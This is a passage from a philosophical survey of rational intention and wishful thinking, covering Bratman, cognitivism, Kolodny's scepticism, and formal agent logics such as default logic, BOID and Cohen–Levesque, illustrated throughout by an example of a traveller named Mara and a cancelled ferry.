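Perhaps a cognitivist could replace the strong condition with a weaker one. Jay Wallace suggests that intending something involves believing only that it is possible. Brunero reports Bratman's objection that a person could then intend to do something and intend not to do it without any conflict among her beliefs, since both can be possible. Mara's beliefs don't conflict either. She believes that a crossing is possible, because the boat and crew are at the quay, and also that it won't happen, so under Wallace's condition she would have nothing to correct.

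Robert Audi's condition is that the person believes success more likely than not. This fits Mara better, since she can hardly think a crossing likely while believing it won't happen. But it fails in another of Brunero's examples. A farmer grows five kinds of fruit and brings four, chosen at random, to market each day. A shopper who knows this can believe she is more likely than not to buy apples, and believe the same of each of the other four. She would still be irrational to intend to buy all five, and her beliefs about what is likely do not explain why.

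Bratman has a separate objection to the cognitivist account of means-end coherence. Suppose a traveller intends to reach New York and thinks he must intend to buy a ticket to get there. He could make his beliefs consistent by coming to believe, falsely, that he intends to buy one, but he would still not intend a means he thinks necessary. Brunero suggests that the cognitivist's best answer may be to deny that this traveller is irrational and say he is only mistaken about his own mind.

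Brunero's more serious objection is that cognitivism is wrong about how people should resolve such conflicts. The traveller can usually tell by introspection that he does not intend to buy a ticket. If his fault lay in his beliefs, he ought to follow this evidence and conclude that he is not going to New York. Cognitivism therefore implies that people in his position should almost always give up their ends. But he could equally resolve the conflict by deciding to buy the ticket, and whether he should depends on his reasons for going.

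In Mara's case, the two ways of resolving the conflict lead to the same result, since both her evidence and her practical reasons favour staying in town. The results differ if the ferry is running but she expects to stay in the harbour pub. Her past evenings support that forecast, and following the evidence alone would mean giving up the crossing. She might more sensibly resolve to walk past the pub, and revise the forecast if she thinks she will keep her resolution. The wide-scope norm allows this, but a cognitivist needs to explain how a resolution can justify changing a belief.

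Brunero is also suspicious of any theory that explains only a few practical norms. It seems irrational to believe that one ought to do something but not intend to do it, and he notes that nobody has given a cognitivist explanation of why. A theory that could explain both this norm and the consistency norm would have an advantage over cognitivism about consistency, though this doesn't refute the cognitivist view.

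### Two targets and one possible hit

Bratman describes someone playing two linked video games who knows he can hit at most one of the two targets. Bratman argues that this player need not intend to hit either target. His argument depends on the claim that the player would be irrational to intend to hit both, because he knows he can't. It also depends on the claim that if the player hits target 1 in the way he was trying to, he hits it intentionally.

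Bratman defends the claim of irrationality against the objection that consistency matters only for plans about the future, whereas the player is acting now. He argues that the game may be part of the player's plan for the day, in which case the player's intentions still have a coordinating role once he starts to play. Bratman also points out that nobody holds beliefs about the present to a weaker standard of consistency than beliefs about the future.

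Another critic might say that the player's only intentional act is to hit one or the other of the two targets, so he would need only a single, consistent intention to do that. Bratman agrees that this describes a shooter with one gun who can aim only in the general direction of two neighbouring targets. But the video-game player tracks each target separately. He adjusts his aim at target 1 according to what he sees of that target, and stops when he sees that he has hit it.

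A critic could also grant that inconsistent intentions are usually irrational but argue that the reward justifies them here. Bratman replies that trying for each target is enough to give the player the best chance of the reward.

Hugh McCann holds that the player does intend both hits. Bratman, in *Rational Planning Agency*, credits him with an early version of the challenge. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, lists three reasons for siding with McCann:

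- Trying to do something implies intending to do it.
- Having something as a settled goal is the same as intending it.
- Doing something intentionally implies intending to do it.

Since shooting at both targets is sensible, any of these would suggest that a person can rationally have intentions that she knows cannot all succeed. Other considerations could then outweigh the demand for consistency. McCann's view is also simpler, since Bratman has to say that the player shoots "with the intention of" hitting target 1 without intending to hit it, which gives the phrase two meanings.

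McCann's view obscures the difference between pursuing a result and planning on it. If the player planned on hitting both targets in the way that Mara plans on crossing, he might promise one friend that he would win on the first machine and another that he would win on the second, knowing that he could not keep both promises. He can avoid this by shooting at both targets without making plans that depend on which one he hits, and Bratman has good reason to want a separate name for that state.

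Even if McCann is right, that does little to show that Mara is rational. For each target, the player doubts that he will hit it but does not believe that he will miss it. Each intention, taken alone, is consistent with his beliefs, so he does not break the norm that Mara breaks. He violates only Bratman's broader demand that all of a person's intentions, taken together, be consistent with her beliefs. Shooting at both targets also improves his chance of winning, whereas giving up a hotel room does not make Mara's ferry more likely to sail.

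Núñez offers a revised norm for people who think the player is rational in intending to hit both targets. Under this norm, a person who intends one outcome must not intend another if she believes that intending the second would prevent the first. The player complies because, although hitting one target would stop him from hitting the other, merely intending to hit it would not. If target 1 were so easy that he was sure to hit it whenever he intended to, intending to hit it would prevent him from hitting target 2, and he would be irrational to intend both.

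Núñez models this on a refinement philosophers have already made to means-end coherence, under which people must intend a necessary means only if they believe they need the intention for it to happen. In an example from John Broome, someone who intends to fly to Venice has to wake at six, but need not intend to, because a neighbour's donkey wakes him at that hour every day.

Mara's intention to cross does not break Núñez's norm, because it does not keep the ferry in port. But suppose she also intends to sleep in a bed tonight, and believes that if she intends to give up the hotel room, she will do so and have nowhere to sleep. Her intention to give up the room then conflicts with her intention to sleep in a bed. Someone who accepted only Núñez's norm could criticise her for giving up the room, but not for intending to cross. Núñez does not argue that his norm should replace the stricter one.

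### Whether plans need a belief in success

Bratman's argument for the asymmetry thesis assumes that intentions can coordinate action without a belief in success. If they can't, the cyclist's intention is as useless for planning as Mara's. David Velleman makes this point with his question about his trip to Chicago. Alonso (2020), in *Planning on a Prior Intention*, calls this objection the Belief Challenge to philosophers who deny that intending involves believing.

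Alfred Mele answers that coordination doesn't require believing one will succeed. He describes a basketball game with three seconds left, in which the Pistons are four points behind and their player Dumars is about to take a foul shot. The team has a plan for this situation, but the players think it will probably fail after his first shot. Dumars's intention to play his part can still guide how he acts with his teammates, and can even lead him to form a further intention to explain the strategy in an interview after the game.

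Alonso objects that the interview doesn't depend on the strategy's success, since Dumars can explain a strategy that failed. The challenge is about plans that can succeed only if an earlier intention succeeds. If a man plans to attend a Bulls game in Chicago because he intends to spend the weekend there, he can't see the game unless he makes the trip. Mara's lift from the pier likewise depends on her crossing.

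Brunero replies to Velleman that people often plan according to how likely an intention is to succeed. When a basketball player takes a shot, a teammate sensibly positions himself for a rebound, whereas he would run back to defend if he assumed the shot would go in. Alonso points out that a rebound depends on the shot missing, so positioning for one is not planning on success. He also finds Brunero's idea incomplete, because Brunero does not explain what planning on a 70% chance involves.

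Decision theory could fill the gap. The traveller would weigh his chance of reaching Chicago against the value of seeing the game and the value of a quiet dinner at home. Alonso thinks this is too demanding, because people often have neither the time nor the energy for such calculations. But they may still be able to manage a rough version. Mara's sister can see without calculating that the small chance of a sailing is not worth losing her bed.

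Bratman answers that a person's intention normally gives her grounds to expect that she will carry it out, and she makes further plans on that expectation. When she is unsure, she can make conditional plans, such as going to the game if she gets to Chicago and cooking at home if she doesn't. Mara's sister does the same when she tells her friend to wait for a call from the deck. Alonso accepts that conditional plans help, but he thinks an uncertain traveller can also simply plan to go to the game. Bratman has not explained how that is possible without a belief in success. Also, even a person with good grounds for expecting success might not conclude that she will succeed.

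Alonso proposes that such plans depend on reliance, which is a willingness to use something as a premise in deliberating, planning and acting. A climber may rely on a rope to hold her weight. A mathematician may rely on an assumption she thinks is false to derive a contradiction from it. Unlike belief, reliance can be adopted at will for practical reasons. If the traveller hears that airline workers may strike, he may no longer believe he will reach Chicago, but he can still rely on being there and buy a ticket for the game.

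The climber's reliance serves her purpose only if the rope really will hold, and a plan to attend the game likewise depends on the traveller's getting to Chicago. In such cases, Alonso says that a person is justified in relying on something only if:

- she has a relevant end;
- she has good reason to believe that relying on it is a means to that end;
- she lacks sufficient evidence that it is false.

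The cyclist can meet these conditions when he plans to read a new book this evening, but Mara can't, because the operator's notice is sufficient evidence that she won't be on the island. Alonso's account therefore defends the asymmetry thesis against the challenge without requiring people to believe that they will succeed.

Alonso thinks that relying on something against overwhelming evidence may be difficult and unjustified, but not impossible. So Mara could rely on the crossing when she gives up her room and still sincerely tell the clerk that there will be no ferry.

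Alonso is not sure that the condition on evidence has to be so strict. He suggests that some confidence in what one relies on, however small, might be enough. Mara might then meet the condition, since the operator could still change its plans. She would still need good reason to think that relying on a sailing served her ends. Her sister can board any ferry that Mara can and has kept a bed in case there isn't one, so it is hard to see what Mara would gain by relying on a sailing.

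### Kolodny's doubt about coherence

Bratman and the cognitivists agree that Mara's combination of attitudes is a fault but disagree about why. Niko Kolodny, Joseph Raz and Sergio Tenenbaum question whether there is any such fault. *Intention* attributes to them the view that requirements such as consistency are a "myth", and that a person's reasons to be consistent are just reasons to act in one way or another. Núñez describes "myth theorists" more broadly as holding that rationality is only a matter of responding correctly to one's reasons, or to the reasons one's evidence makes available.

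Someone with this view could explain the appearance of irrationality in Mara's case as follows:

1. Either Mara's evidence justifies believing that the ferry won't sail, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, she has poor reason to plan on crossing, so her intention is at fault.
3. If it doesn't, her belief is at fault.
4. In either case one of her attitudes lacks good reasons, and the inconsistency is only a sign of this.

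On this account, Mara's only mistake is planning her evening around a ferry that she has every reason to think is cancelled. Bratman would say that she is also incoherent. It is hard to see what this second criticism adds, especially since Bratman explains the value of coherence by its contribution to good planning.

Ties between options provide a better case for a separate requirement. Suppose two ferries leave at the same time for two islands that Mara would equally like to visit. She has enough reason to intend to visit either island, but it would be irrational to intend to visit both. *Intention* reports that Bratman uses such ties against Davidson's theory of intention, on which intending is a kind of judgement about what is desirable. If that judgement is only that an option is no worse than the others, the theory permits a person to intend two equally good options that she knows are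 incompatible. Kolodny's side could answer that the only thing wrong with intending both is that Mara has no reason to buy a second ticket she can't use.

This can't happen in quite the same way between an intention and a belief. If the evidence about whether the ferry will sail is evenly balanced, Mara should suspend judgement, and she would not be justified in believing that it won't sail. Kolodny's doubt is therefore harder to answer for the norm against wishful intention than for the norm against incompatible intentions.

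Step 2 could fail, though, if Mara had a reason to intend the crossing that did not depend on making it. Someone might pay her just for having the intention, as the billionaire offers to do in Kavka's toxin puzzle. Her belief would then be justified and her intention profitable, but Bratman could still call the combination irrational. A myth theorist would have to accept the combination or argue that payment for an intention is the wrong kind of reason to have it.

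Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, argues more generally that philosophers have given intentions too large a role in the theory of practical rationality, and that actions should have the main role again. In Mara's case, that would mean criticising what she did about the hotel room more than the state of mind in which she did it. A defender of the norm can reply that a friend who heard Mara say both that she was going to be on the ferry and that it wouldn't sail could tell that something was wrong before she gave anything up, without seeing the operator's notice or knowing why she wanted to cross. Kolodny could accept this, because the conflict between her two statements can be a useful and reliable sign of a mistake without being another mistake.

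## How default logic stops desires from overriding beliefs

Bratman's norm rules out Mara's combination of attitudes but gives no procedure for avoiding it. Designers of artificial agents need such a procedure because they must specify exactly which goals an agent adopts when its beliefs and desires conflict. Several have used default logic, a formal theory of reasoning with rules that allow exceptions.

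### Default rules and extensions

A default rule is a rule of inference that applies unless its conclusion conflicts with something already accepted. Someone who uses the rule "if it is a bird, it flies" will conclude that a particular bird flies, unless she has accepted that it doesn't. If she later learns that the bird is a penguin, she has to take the conclusion back. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

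Default rules can also conflict. Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, gives the example of a porch light. He has a reason to believe the light is off, because he asked his daughter to turn it off, and a reason to believe it is on, because it was on when he last saw it. If each reason is a default rule, he can apply either but not both. This gives two extensions, which are consistent sets of conclusions reached by applying as many default rules as possible. The light is off in one and on in the other. He settles on "off" because his daughter is fairly reliable.

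The logic that Thomason uses comes from Raymond Reiter. One way to find out whether a set of conclusions is an extension is to guess and check:

1. Guess the complete set of conclusions.
2. Start from the known facts. Apply, one at a time, any rule whose condition is already among the conclusions reached so far and whose own conclusion does not contradict the guess.
3. When no rule adds anything more, compare the result with the guess. If they are the same, the guess is an extension.

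The final comparison rules out guesses that contain unsupported conclusions. If Thomason guessed that the light was off and broken, the process would never produce "broken", so his guess would fail.

### The hiker who would rather stay dry

Most planning programs take their goals as given, but people often drop goals while they plan. Thomason gives the example of a traveller planning a long-awaited holiday who works out the cost and travel time, finds both excessive, and decides to visit fewer places. To model this, Thomason treats desires as default rules too. A desire can then produce a goal, but the agent drops that goal if it conflicts with something they accept.

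The danger is that a desire can now lead to a conclusion in the same way as a belief. Thomason's hiker has three rules:

- Belief: it will rain.
- Belief: if it rains, I will get wet.
- Desire: if it rains, I will not get wet.

If all the rules have equal priority, the hiker first concludes that it will rain. She can then apply either of the other two rules, but not both, which gives two extensions, {rain, wet} and {rain, not wet}. Neither extension is preferred, so she may conclude that she will walk through the rain and stay dry.

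Thomason removes the dry extension by ranking beliefs above desires. An agent may not apply a desire rule if it conflicts with belief rules whose conditions are already among the conclusions. Suppose the hiker guesses {rain, not wet}. She starts with no facts and applies the rule that it will rain. She can't apply "if it rains, I will get wet", because that contradicts her guess. But this belief rule still blocks the desire rule, because rain is already among her conclusions. The process stops at {rain}, which doesn't match her guess, so {rain, not wet} is not an extension. If she guesses {rain, wet} instead, the two belief rules produce exactly that set, so it is the only extension.

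The beliefs don't have to be certain for this to work. The forecast may be wrong, and the hiker would drop her conclusion if she heard a better forecast. Until then, her dislike of getting wet is no reason to expect to stay dry.

The ranking has a gap, however, because it compares a desire only with belief rules whose conditions the agent has already established. Suppose the hiker's desire to stay dry is unconditional, and she applies it before she has concluded that it will rain. No belief rule conflicts with it yet, so she adds "not wet", and the dry set is an extension again. A stricter procedure would apply all the available belief rules before any desire.

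The dry extension is a case of wishful belief, but Mara's mistake is a different one. Default logic has trouble representing it because an extension is a single consistent set that contains both what an agent expects and what it is aiming at. It can't contain both "I will be on the ferry" and "I will not be on the ferry". If Mara's forecast outranks her desire, she gives up the crossing, and if her desire outranks her forecast, she expects to cross. But Mara gave up her hotel room and still aimed to cross while expecting that she wouldn't.

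The ranking also must not apply to beliefs and desires that only seem to conflict. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, describe an agent that believes its fence is white and wants it to be green. The agent can hold both without wishful thinking, because the belief is about the present and the desire is about the future, and the agent can paint the fence. Mara's belief and desire do conflict, because both are about tonight's sailing.

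### A desire that meets no opposition

Ranking helps only when there is a belief for the desire to conflict with. Thomason shows this with a customer who wants decaffeinated coffee and has no idea whether the café serves it. He has two rules:

- Desire: I will have decaf.
- Belief: if I have decaf, decaf is available.

The desire rule conflicts with nothing, so the customer concludes that he will have decaf. The belief rule then leads him to conclude that decaf is available. This is the only extension, and in it his belief that the café has decaf is based on his desire for some.

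The belief is sensible, since anyone holding a cup of decaf can infer that the café had some. But the customer applies it to a cup he has only wished for. Thomason does not think this makes his own logic unsound. The extension correctly describes the best outcome the customer's beliefs allow, but that is of little use to someone who wants to know how to get a cup of coffee.

Thomason's umbrella example has the same structure. He is away from home, believes that his umbrella is at home now, and would like to have it in an hour. This belief does not contradict his desire, because they concern different times. If waiting counts as an action, nothing so far stops him from planning to wait for an hour and concluding that he will then have his umbrella.

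### Keeping only plans that beliefs support

Thomason's repair is to make the agent show how it will reach its goals. He calls the logic described so far BD, for belief and desire, and adds planning to it to make BDP. Statements in BDP say what holds after each step of a plan, so the umbrella can be at home at the start and in his hand after the second step. An agent finds an acceptable plan as follows:

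1. It uses its ranked belief and desire rules to find an extension. This describes the starting situation together with the goals it would like to reach.
2. It adds a list of actions to this extension.
3. It starts again from the known facts and the list of actions, this time using only its belief rules.
4. It keeps the plan only if it reaches the same conclusions as before, including the goals.

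A desire can therefore propose a goal, but it can't serve as evidence that the agent will reach it.

If Thomason plans to wait for his umbrella, he can infer from his belief rules only that the umbrella is at home and that he has waited. He can't infer that he has the umbrella, so he has to reject the plan. If he plans to walk home and pick it up, he can infer that he will have it, because he believes that walking home will take him to the umbrella and that picking it up will put it in his hand.

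The café customer also has to reject his plan. Ordering decaf will get him a cup only if the café has some, and his desire is his only basis for thinking it does. In another version of the example, he believes that the café has coffee and that a café with coffee also has decaf. The one-step plan of ordering decaf then passes the test.

The hiker has two acceptable plans. She can walk home and change into dry clothes, which means two extra hours of walking, or she can hike on and stay wet. BDP does not determine which is better, and Thomason leaves that to a comparison of their drawbacks. But hiking on and staying dry is no longer an option.

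BDP is stricter in one respect than Bratman, who allows people to intend an outcome without believing that it will happen. Thomason gives the example of an agent that wants to put block A on block B. It believes that A is on the table but doesn't know whether a third block, C, is on top of B. Since it can't show that any sequence of moves would work, it has no acceptable plan. A version of Mara who had heard nothing about the ferry would be in the same position. BDP is more lenient with the forgetful cyclist, because it assumes that an agent carries out every action in its plan. If stopping at the bookstore is one of the cyclist's planned actions, his doubt about whether he will remember to stop doesn't affect the reasoning.

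Thomason accepts that agents with incomplete information may end up with few plans or none. He suggests they could experiment, include actions that gather information, or reason with probabilities. BDP also leaves out risk, and Thomason thinks it suits cases where the consequences of acting on a false belief are bearable.

A little wishful thinking can still pass the test. An agent can move a block only if nothing is on top of it, so if it moves block A to the table, block B was not on A beforehand. Suppose the agent doesn't know where B is and wishes that B were not on A. It can list "move A to the table" as a step, then conclude from its beliefs and its plan that B is not on A. Likewise, a traveller who had heard nothing about the ferry could list "board the ferry" as a step and conclude that the ferry was running. Mara could not do this, because the step would contradict her belief that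 the ferry is not running.

Thomason points out that the rule about moving A is true but not causal, because moving a block does not cause it to have been clear beforehand. He could solve the problem by banning rules of this form, but he thinks it would be arbitrary to exclude true statements on that basis. He would prefer a logic that represents causes explicitly.

### Agents with obligations and intentions

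Broersen and colleagues describe the BOID architecture, which extends Thomason's logic. The letters stand for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and each of these has its own set of default rules. A priority function gives every rule a number, and the agent works out its goals in four steps:

1. It starts with its observations, which no rule can override.
2. It looks for rules whose conditions are already among its conclusions, and whose own conclusions are new and consistent with them.
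3. It applies the one with the highest priority. If several rules tie, it applies each of them separately and continues with several sets of conclusions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no rule adds anything.

In *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (2002), Dastani and van der Torre use the priority function to define types of agent. An agent is "realistic" if all its belief rules have higher priority than any of its obligation, intention or desire rules. That leaves six ways to order the other three kinds of rule. An agent is "stable" if its intentions outrank its desires, "social" if its obligations outrank its desires, and "selfish" if its desires outrank its obligations.

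One of their examples is an agent that intends to go to a conference. It has an obligation not to spend too much, so it should combine a cheap flight with a better hotel or an expensive flight with a budget hotel. It wants the better hotel, but it believes that the secretary has booked an expensive flight. It could satisfy any three of these attitudes, but not all four. The example can be written as five rules:

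- Belief: the flight is expensive.
- Intention: I will go to the conference.
- Obligation: if I go and the flight is expensive, I will take the budget hotel.
- Obligation: if I go and take the better hotel, the flight will be cheap.
- Desire: if I go, I will take the better hotel.

The agent's conclusions depend on how it ranks the four kinds of rule.

| Ranking, highest first | Conclusions, in the order reached |
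|---|---|
| Beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires | Expensive flight, conference, budget hotel |
| Beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations | Expensive flight, conference, better hotel |
| Intentions, desires, obligations, beliefs | Conference, better hotel, cheap flight |

The agents in the first two rows are realistic. The social one takes the budget hotel, and the selfish one overspends. If obligations and desires had the same priority, there would be two extensions, one for each hotel. The agent in the last row ranks its beliefs lowest. The secretary has already booked an expensive flight, but the agent concludes that its flight is cheap, because that would let it have the better hotel without overspending.

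Because a realistic agent applies all the belief rules it can before any others, it avoids the gap in Thomason's ranking. The hiker would conclude that she was going to get wet before she considered her desire to stay dry. But a realistic agent can still end up in a state like Mara's if its designer writes its beliefs in the wrong direction. Suppose it has these rules:

- Belief: the ferry is off.
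- Belief: if I am on the ferry, the ferry is not off.
- Desire: I will be on the ferry.

The agent first concludes that the ferry is off. It can't yet apply the second belief, because it hasn't concluded that it will be on the ferry. It therefore applies the desire, which doesn't directly contradict anything it has accepted. The condition of the second belief is now met, but the agent can't apply that belief because its conclusion contradicts "the ferry is off". The agent ends up expecting the ferry not to run and planning to be on it. Default rules only go from condition to conclusion, so the agent never reasons from the cancellation to its own absence from the ferry. If its designer had written "if the ferry is off, I will not be on it", the agent would have dropped the goal.

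Broersen and colleagues discuss a conflict with this structure, using abstract letters, and allow this result. They propose a test called a priori realism, which compares an agent's conclusions with those it would reach without its desires. Roughly, an agent fails if a desire makes it abandon a belief it would otherwise have held. An agent would fail if it concluded that it would be on the ferry and that the ferry was therefore running, but it passes if it still believes the ferry is cancelled and plans to board anyway. The test therefore guards against wishful belief but not wishful intention. An agent that plans to board a ferry it believes is cancelled would fail Thomason's planning test, because it can't show from its beliefs that it will get aboard.

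### Conditional plans and second choices

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID\**, trace the decaf problem to the direction of the rules. Beliefs lead from what an agent has observed to what it can expect, while desires lead from a purpose back to what it requires. They therefore add rules that work backwards. In their example, an agent that wants dinner needs to buy pasta, and to buy pasta it needs to go to the supermarket. Going to the supermarket is something the agent can do, so it forms an intention to go.

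In the decaf example, the chain ends in a condition the customer can't bring about, namely that the café has decaf. He forms the conditional intention to have decaf if it is available, without concluding that it is, and this intention leads to nothing more until he finds out. If he firmly believes that there is no decaf, he drops any intention to have some.

This gives a better account of Mara's sister than BDP does. She wants to cross but can't show that any plan would get her across, so BDP leaves her without one. With backward rules, she can intend to cross if the ferry sails. However, an agent drops its intention only if the belief that rules it out appears in every extension of its beliefs. If the sister had equally good reasons to think that the ferry was cancelled and that it was running, she could keep her conditional intention. Mara has no conflicting evidence, so she would have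 to give up hers.

In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) give each agent a list of acceptable outcomes in order of preference. For example, on Saturday afternoon Alice would most like to visit John, then to visit her parents, then to watch a film at home. When she learns that John is away, she intends to visit her parents. Visiting John is still her goal in their terminology, because a goal is the outcome an agent prefers, while an intention must also be compatible with what the agent believes. In the same way, catching the ferry could remain Mara's goal while she intended to spend the night at the hotel.

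### Modelling a wishful thinker

All these systems are meant to prevent wishful thinking. Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, also shows how to model an agent who engages in it. In his logic, an agent ranks possible worlds once by plausibility and once by desirability. It believes whatever is true in all of its most plausible worlds. It strongly desires an outcome if it finds every world with that outcome better than every world without it. For an ideal agent, the two rankings are independent.

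Lorini turns an ideal agent into a wishful thinker by requiring that the agent's most plausible worlds either all be among its most desirable worlds or all be among its least desirable ones. Therefore, if the agent strongly desires an outcome and does not believe that it is false, the agent believes that it is true.

Suppose a traveller strongly desires that the ferry will sail. If all her most plausible worlds are among the most desirable, the ferry sails in all of them, and she believes it will sail. If they are all among the least desirable, the ferry sails in none of them, and she believes it won't. She therefore can't suspend judgement. This is the mistake of the café customer, who had no belief either way and so believed what he wanted. Lorini's wishful thinker doesn't make the dry hiker's mistake, because if she believes an outcome won't happen, she keeps that belief however strongly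 she desires the outcome.

Lorini's constraint has the odd side effect of making a wishful thinker thoroughly pessimistic when she believes she can't have what she most wants. Suppose the traveller believes the ferry won't sail, and would prefer a warm room to a cold one if she has to stay in town. The constraint requires all her most plausible worlds to be among the very worst, so she must also believe that her room will be cold. A weaker constraint could avoid this and still prevent her from suspending judgement about the ferry. Lorini leaves a fuller analysis of wishful thinkers to future work.

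### Letting goals break a tie between beliefs

Not everyone thinks that goals should be kept out of belief altogether. Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009), in *The role of goals in belief selection*, argue that an agent may use its goals to choose between sets of beliefs when it has no other reason to prefer either. Their example is a politician who wants to win re-election and believes three things:

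- A liberal policy will reduce unemployment.
- Higher government spending will reduce unemployment.
- Lower unemployment will get him re-elected.

A trustworthy adviser then convinces him that a liberal policy will not get him re-elected. He now has to give up either his belief about liberal policy or his belief about what wins elections, and his evidence supports both equally.

Boella and colleagues compare the two choices case by case. Suppose lower unemployment would get him re-elected. If he keeps believing this, he can increase spending and win, but if he gives up the belief, he will do nothing and lose. If lower unemployment would not get him re-elected, he will lose whichever belief he keeps. So if re-election is all he cares about, he can't do worse by keeping his belief about elections, and he may do better.

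The politician would also like his liberal view of the economy to be correct. Boella and colleagues say that keeping his belief in liberal policy for that reason would be wishful thinking. Believing in the policy would not make it work, and he could lose the chance to win by other means. In their view, a person may favour a belief because it keeps a goal within reach, but is at fault for choosing a belief because they want it to be true.

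The case-by-case argument is weaker when acting on the belief has a drawback. Suppose the politician also prefers not to increase spending, but cares more about re-election.

| His choice | Lower unemployment would win the election | Lower unemployment would not win it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the belief about elections, and spend | He wins, at the cost of higher spending | He loses, and has raised spending for nothing |
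| Give up the belief, and do not spend | He loses, but avoids the spending | He loses, but avoids the spending |

Neither choice is now better in every case. Boella and colleagues consider three decision rules. Under a cautious rule, which compares the worst outcomes, he should give up the belief about elections. Under a rule they call "Wishful Thinking", which compares the best outcomes, he should keep it. A neutral rule, which compares all the outcomes in pairs, gives a tie.

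The name "Wishful Thinking" is confusing here. When re-election was all that mattered, this rule selected the same belief as the case-by-case argument that Boella and colleagues defend as rational. The rule depends only on the best outcome each belief makes possible, so it measures how optimistic the politician is about his prospects, not whether he chose the belief because he wanted it to be true.

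The argument also assumes that what an agent believes does not affect the facts. Boella and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known fallacy about nuclear weapons. If there is going to be a war, everyone will die whether or not the country arms, so it may as well save the money. If there isn't going to be a war, arming would be a waste. The conclusion that the country should disarm does not follow, because disarming could make war more likely. The politician's case avoids this problem because his opinion about what wins elections does not change how people vote.

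Even when the evidence is balanced, the politician may not need to choose a belief. Boella and colleagues assume that he does, partly because an agent with limited resources can't keep every possibility in mind. But in Alonso's terms, he could rely on the claim that lower unemployment wins elections without believing it. That would be safer, because if he believed it, he might also use it where the stakes are different. For example, if he assured a donor that his spending plan would win the election, he would be presenting his own goal as evidence.

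Mara can't appeal to tie-breaking, because the operator's notice settles that the ferry is off. Suppose instead she had found two equally reliable notices, one saying that the ferry was off and the other that it was running. Her goal might then give her a reason to go to the harbour, but it would not justify giving up her hotel room.

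## How possible-worlds logics tie intentions to beliefs

Default logic does not allow Mara to hold both her forecast and her plan, but possible-worlds logics do, because they give different attitudes separate sets of accessible worlds. A logician who wants to rule out this combination has to add a realism constraint. There are several such constraints, and some have unwelcome consequences for people who are not in Mara's state.

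### Cohen and Levesque's definitions

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a world is a single line of events running from the past into the future. An agent believes whatever is true in all her belief-accessible worlds (belief worlds, for short). Her goal worlds are the ones she has chosen to pursue, and she has as a goal whatever is true in all of them. Intentions have no worlds of their own, because the logic defines them in terms of goals and beliefs. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the three steps of the definition:

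- An agent has an outcome as an achievement goal if it comes about later in all her goal worlds and she believes that it is not true yet.
- The goal is persistent if she will not drop it until she believes either that she has achieved it or that it will never come about.
- She intends an action if she has a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that she was about to do it.

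The belief in the last step excludes accidents. If Mara fell asleep on a crate and a docker loaded it onto the ferry, she would be aboard without having done what she intended. The definition of intending an outcome is similar and requires the agent to have a persistent goal of bringing it about by her own action.

Cohen and Levesque's realism constraint is that every goal world must also be a belief world, and that there must be at least one goal world. If B is the set of belief worlds and G the set of goal worlds, then G ⊆ B and G ≠ ∅. It follows that nobody can intend an outcome that she is certain will never occur. Suppose Mara is certain that she will never board tonight's ferry:

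1. She never boards it in any world in B.
2. Since G ⊆ B, she never boards it in any world in G.
3. If boarding were an achievement goal of hers, she would board later in every world in G.
4. G contains at least one world. By step 2 she never boards in that world, so boarding cannot be an achievement goal of hers.
5. To intend to board, she would need a persistent goal of having boarded in a particular way. Every persistent goal is an achievement goal, and she can't have boarded in any way without boarding, so the same argument rules out the intention.

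Step 4 depends on G not being empty. If Mara had no goal worlds, every claim would be trivially true in all of them, so she would have both catching the ferry and missing it as goals.

Suppose that ten worlds are compatible with Mara's beliefs, differing in the weather, how busy the harbour pub is and what the ferry operator does. If the ferry stays in port in all ten, she cannot intend to be on it. If the operator changes its mind in one of them and she gets aboard, she can take that world as her only goal world. She then boards in every goal world, so she can have the crossing as an achievement goal, and she can intend it if she is also committed to it. In that world, she must believe just before she steps onto the ferry that she will board, but she does not have to believe it now.

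### How much belief the definition requires

Small changes to the definition greatly change what an agent must believe. In Meyer and colleagues' simplified version, an agent intends an outcome if it is a persistent goal of hers and she believes that she will at some point do something that brings it about. This requires her to succeed in every belief world, because each world is a single line with no branches for things she could do but doesn't. Meyer and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a belief that she *can* achieve the outcome. Mara would need a sailing in all ten of her belief worlds. The forgetful cyclist could not intend to stop at the bookstore either, because he rides past it in some of his. The simplified definition therefore contains the strong belief condition, which the original does not. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary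 Version)* (2016) instead gives an agent two sets of beliefs, only one of which assumes that her intentions succeed.

Meyer and colleagues also report a variant by Sadek and Bretier, who replace the belief with a goal. The agent only needs to have the goal that some action of hers will eventually lead to the outcome, perhaps by prompting someone else to act. Sadek and Bretier were thinking of cooperation, but their definition also fits Mara's case, since she can't cross unless the operator sails. Again, it is enough that the operator sails in one of her ten worlds.

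Creel and colleagues revise the original definition for a different reason. The logician Munindar Singh had noticed that it prevents anyone from intentionally doing the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true, and a lumberjack who has just swung his axe can't believe that he hasn't. Creel and colleagues answer that he intends each stroke to have its own result, a slightly deeper cut. They then distinguish weak intentions from strong ones. A weak intention is a persistent goal of having done something with a certain result. A strong intention also requires the agent to believe that she is now doing it and that it will have that result.

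On this account, Mara can have a weak intention to cross while she is still in town and sails in only one in ten of the worlds she considers possible. She can't have a strong intention until she is sure of getting aboard. This seems reasonable for her, but it fits Davidson's man with the carbon paper poorly. He doubts that the tenth copy is coming through, so he would have no strong intention to make ten copies even while making them.

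Another revision weakens what the agent must believe about the present. As Meyer and colleagues explain, Cohen and Levesque require her to believe that the outcome is not true yet, while Herzig and Longin require only that she does not already believe it is true. Herzig and Longin also change the goal itself, from the outcome occurring to the agent coming to *believe* it has occurred. Suppose a general sends a message and is sure he will never find out whether it arrived. Its arrival can be his achievement goal under the original definition but not under the revised one. The revision makes sense of how people know when to stop pursuing a goal, but it seems to exclude some goals people have when they write wills. Someone who leaves her house to her niece can still have the goal that her niece receives it, even though she is sure she will never learn that this has happened.

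### Intending dental treatment without intending the pain

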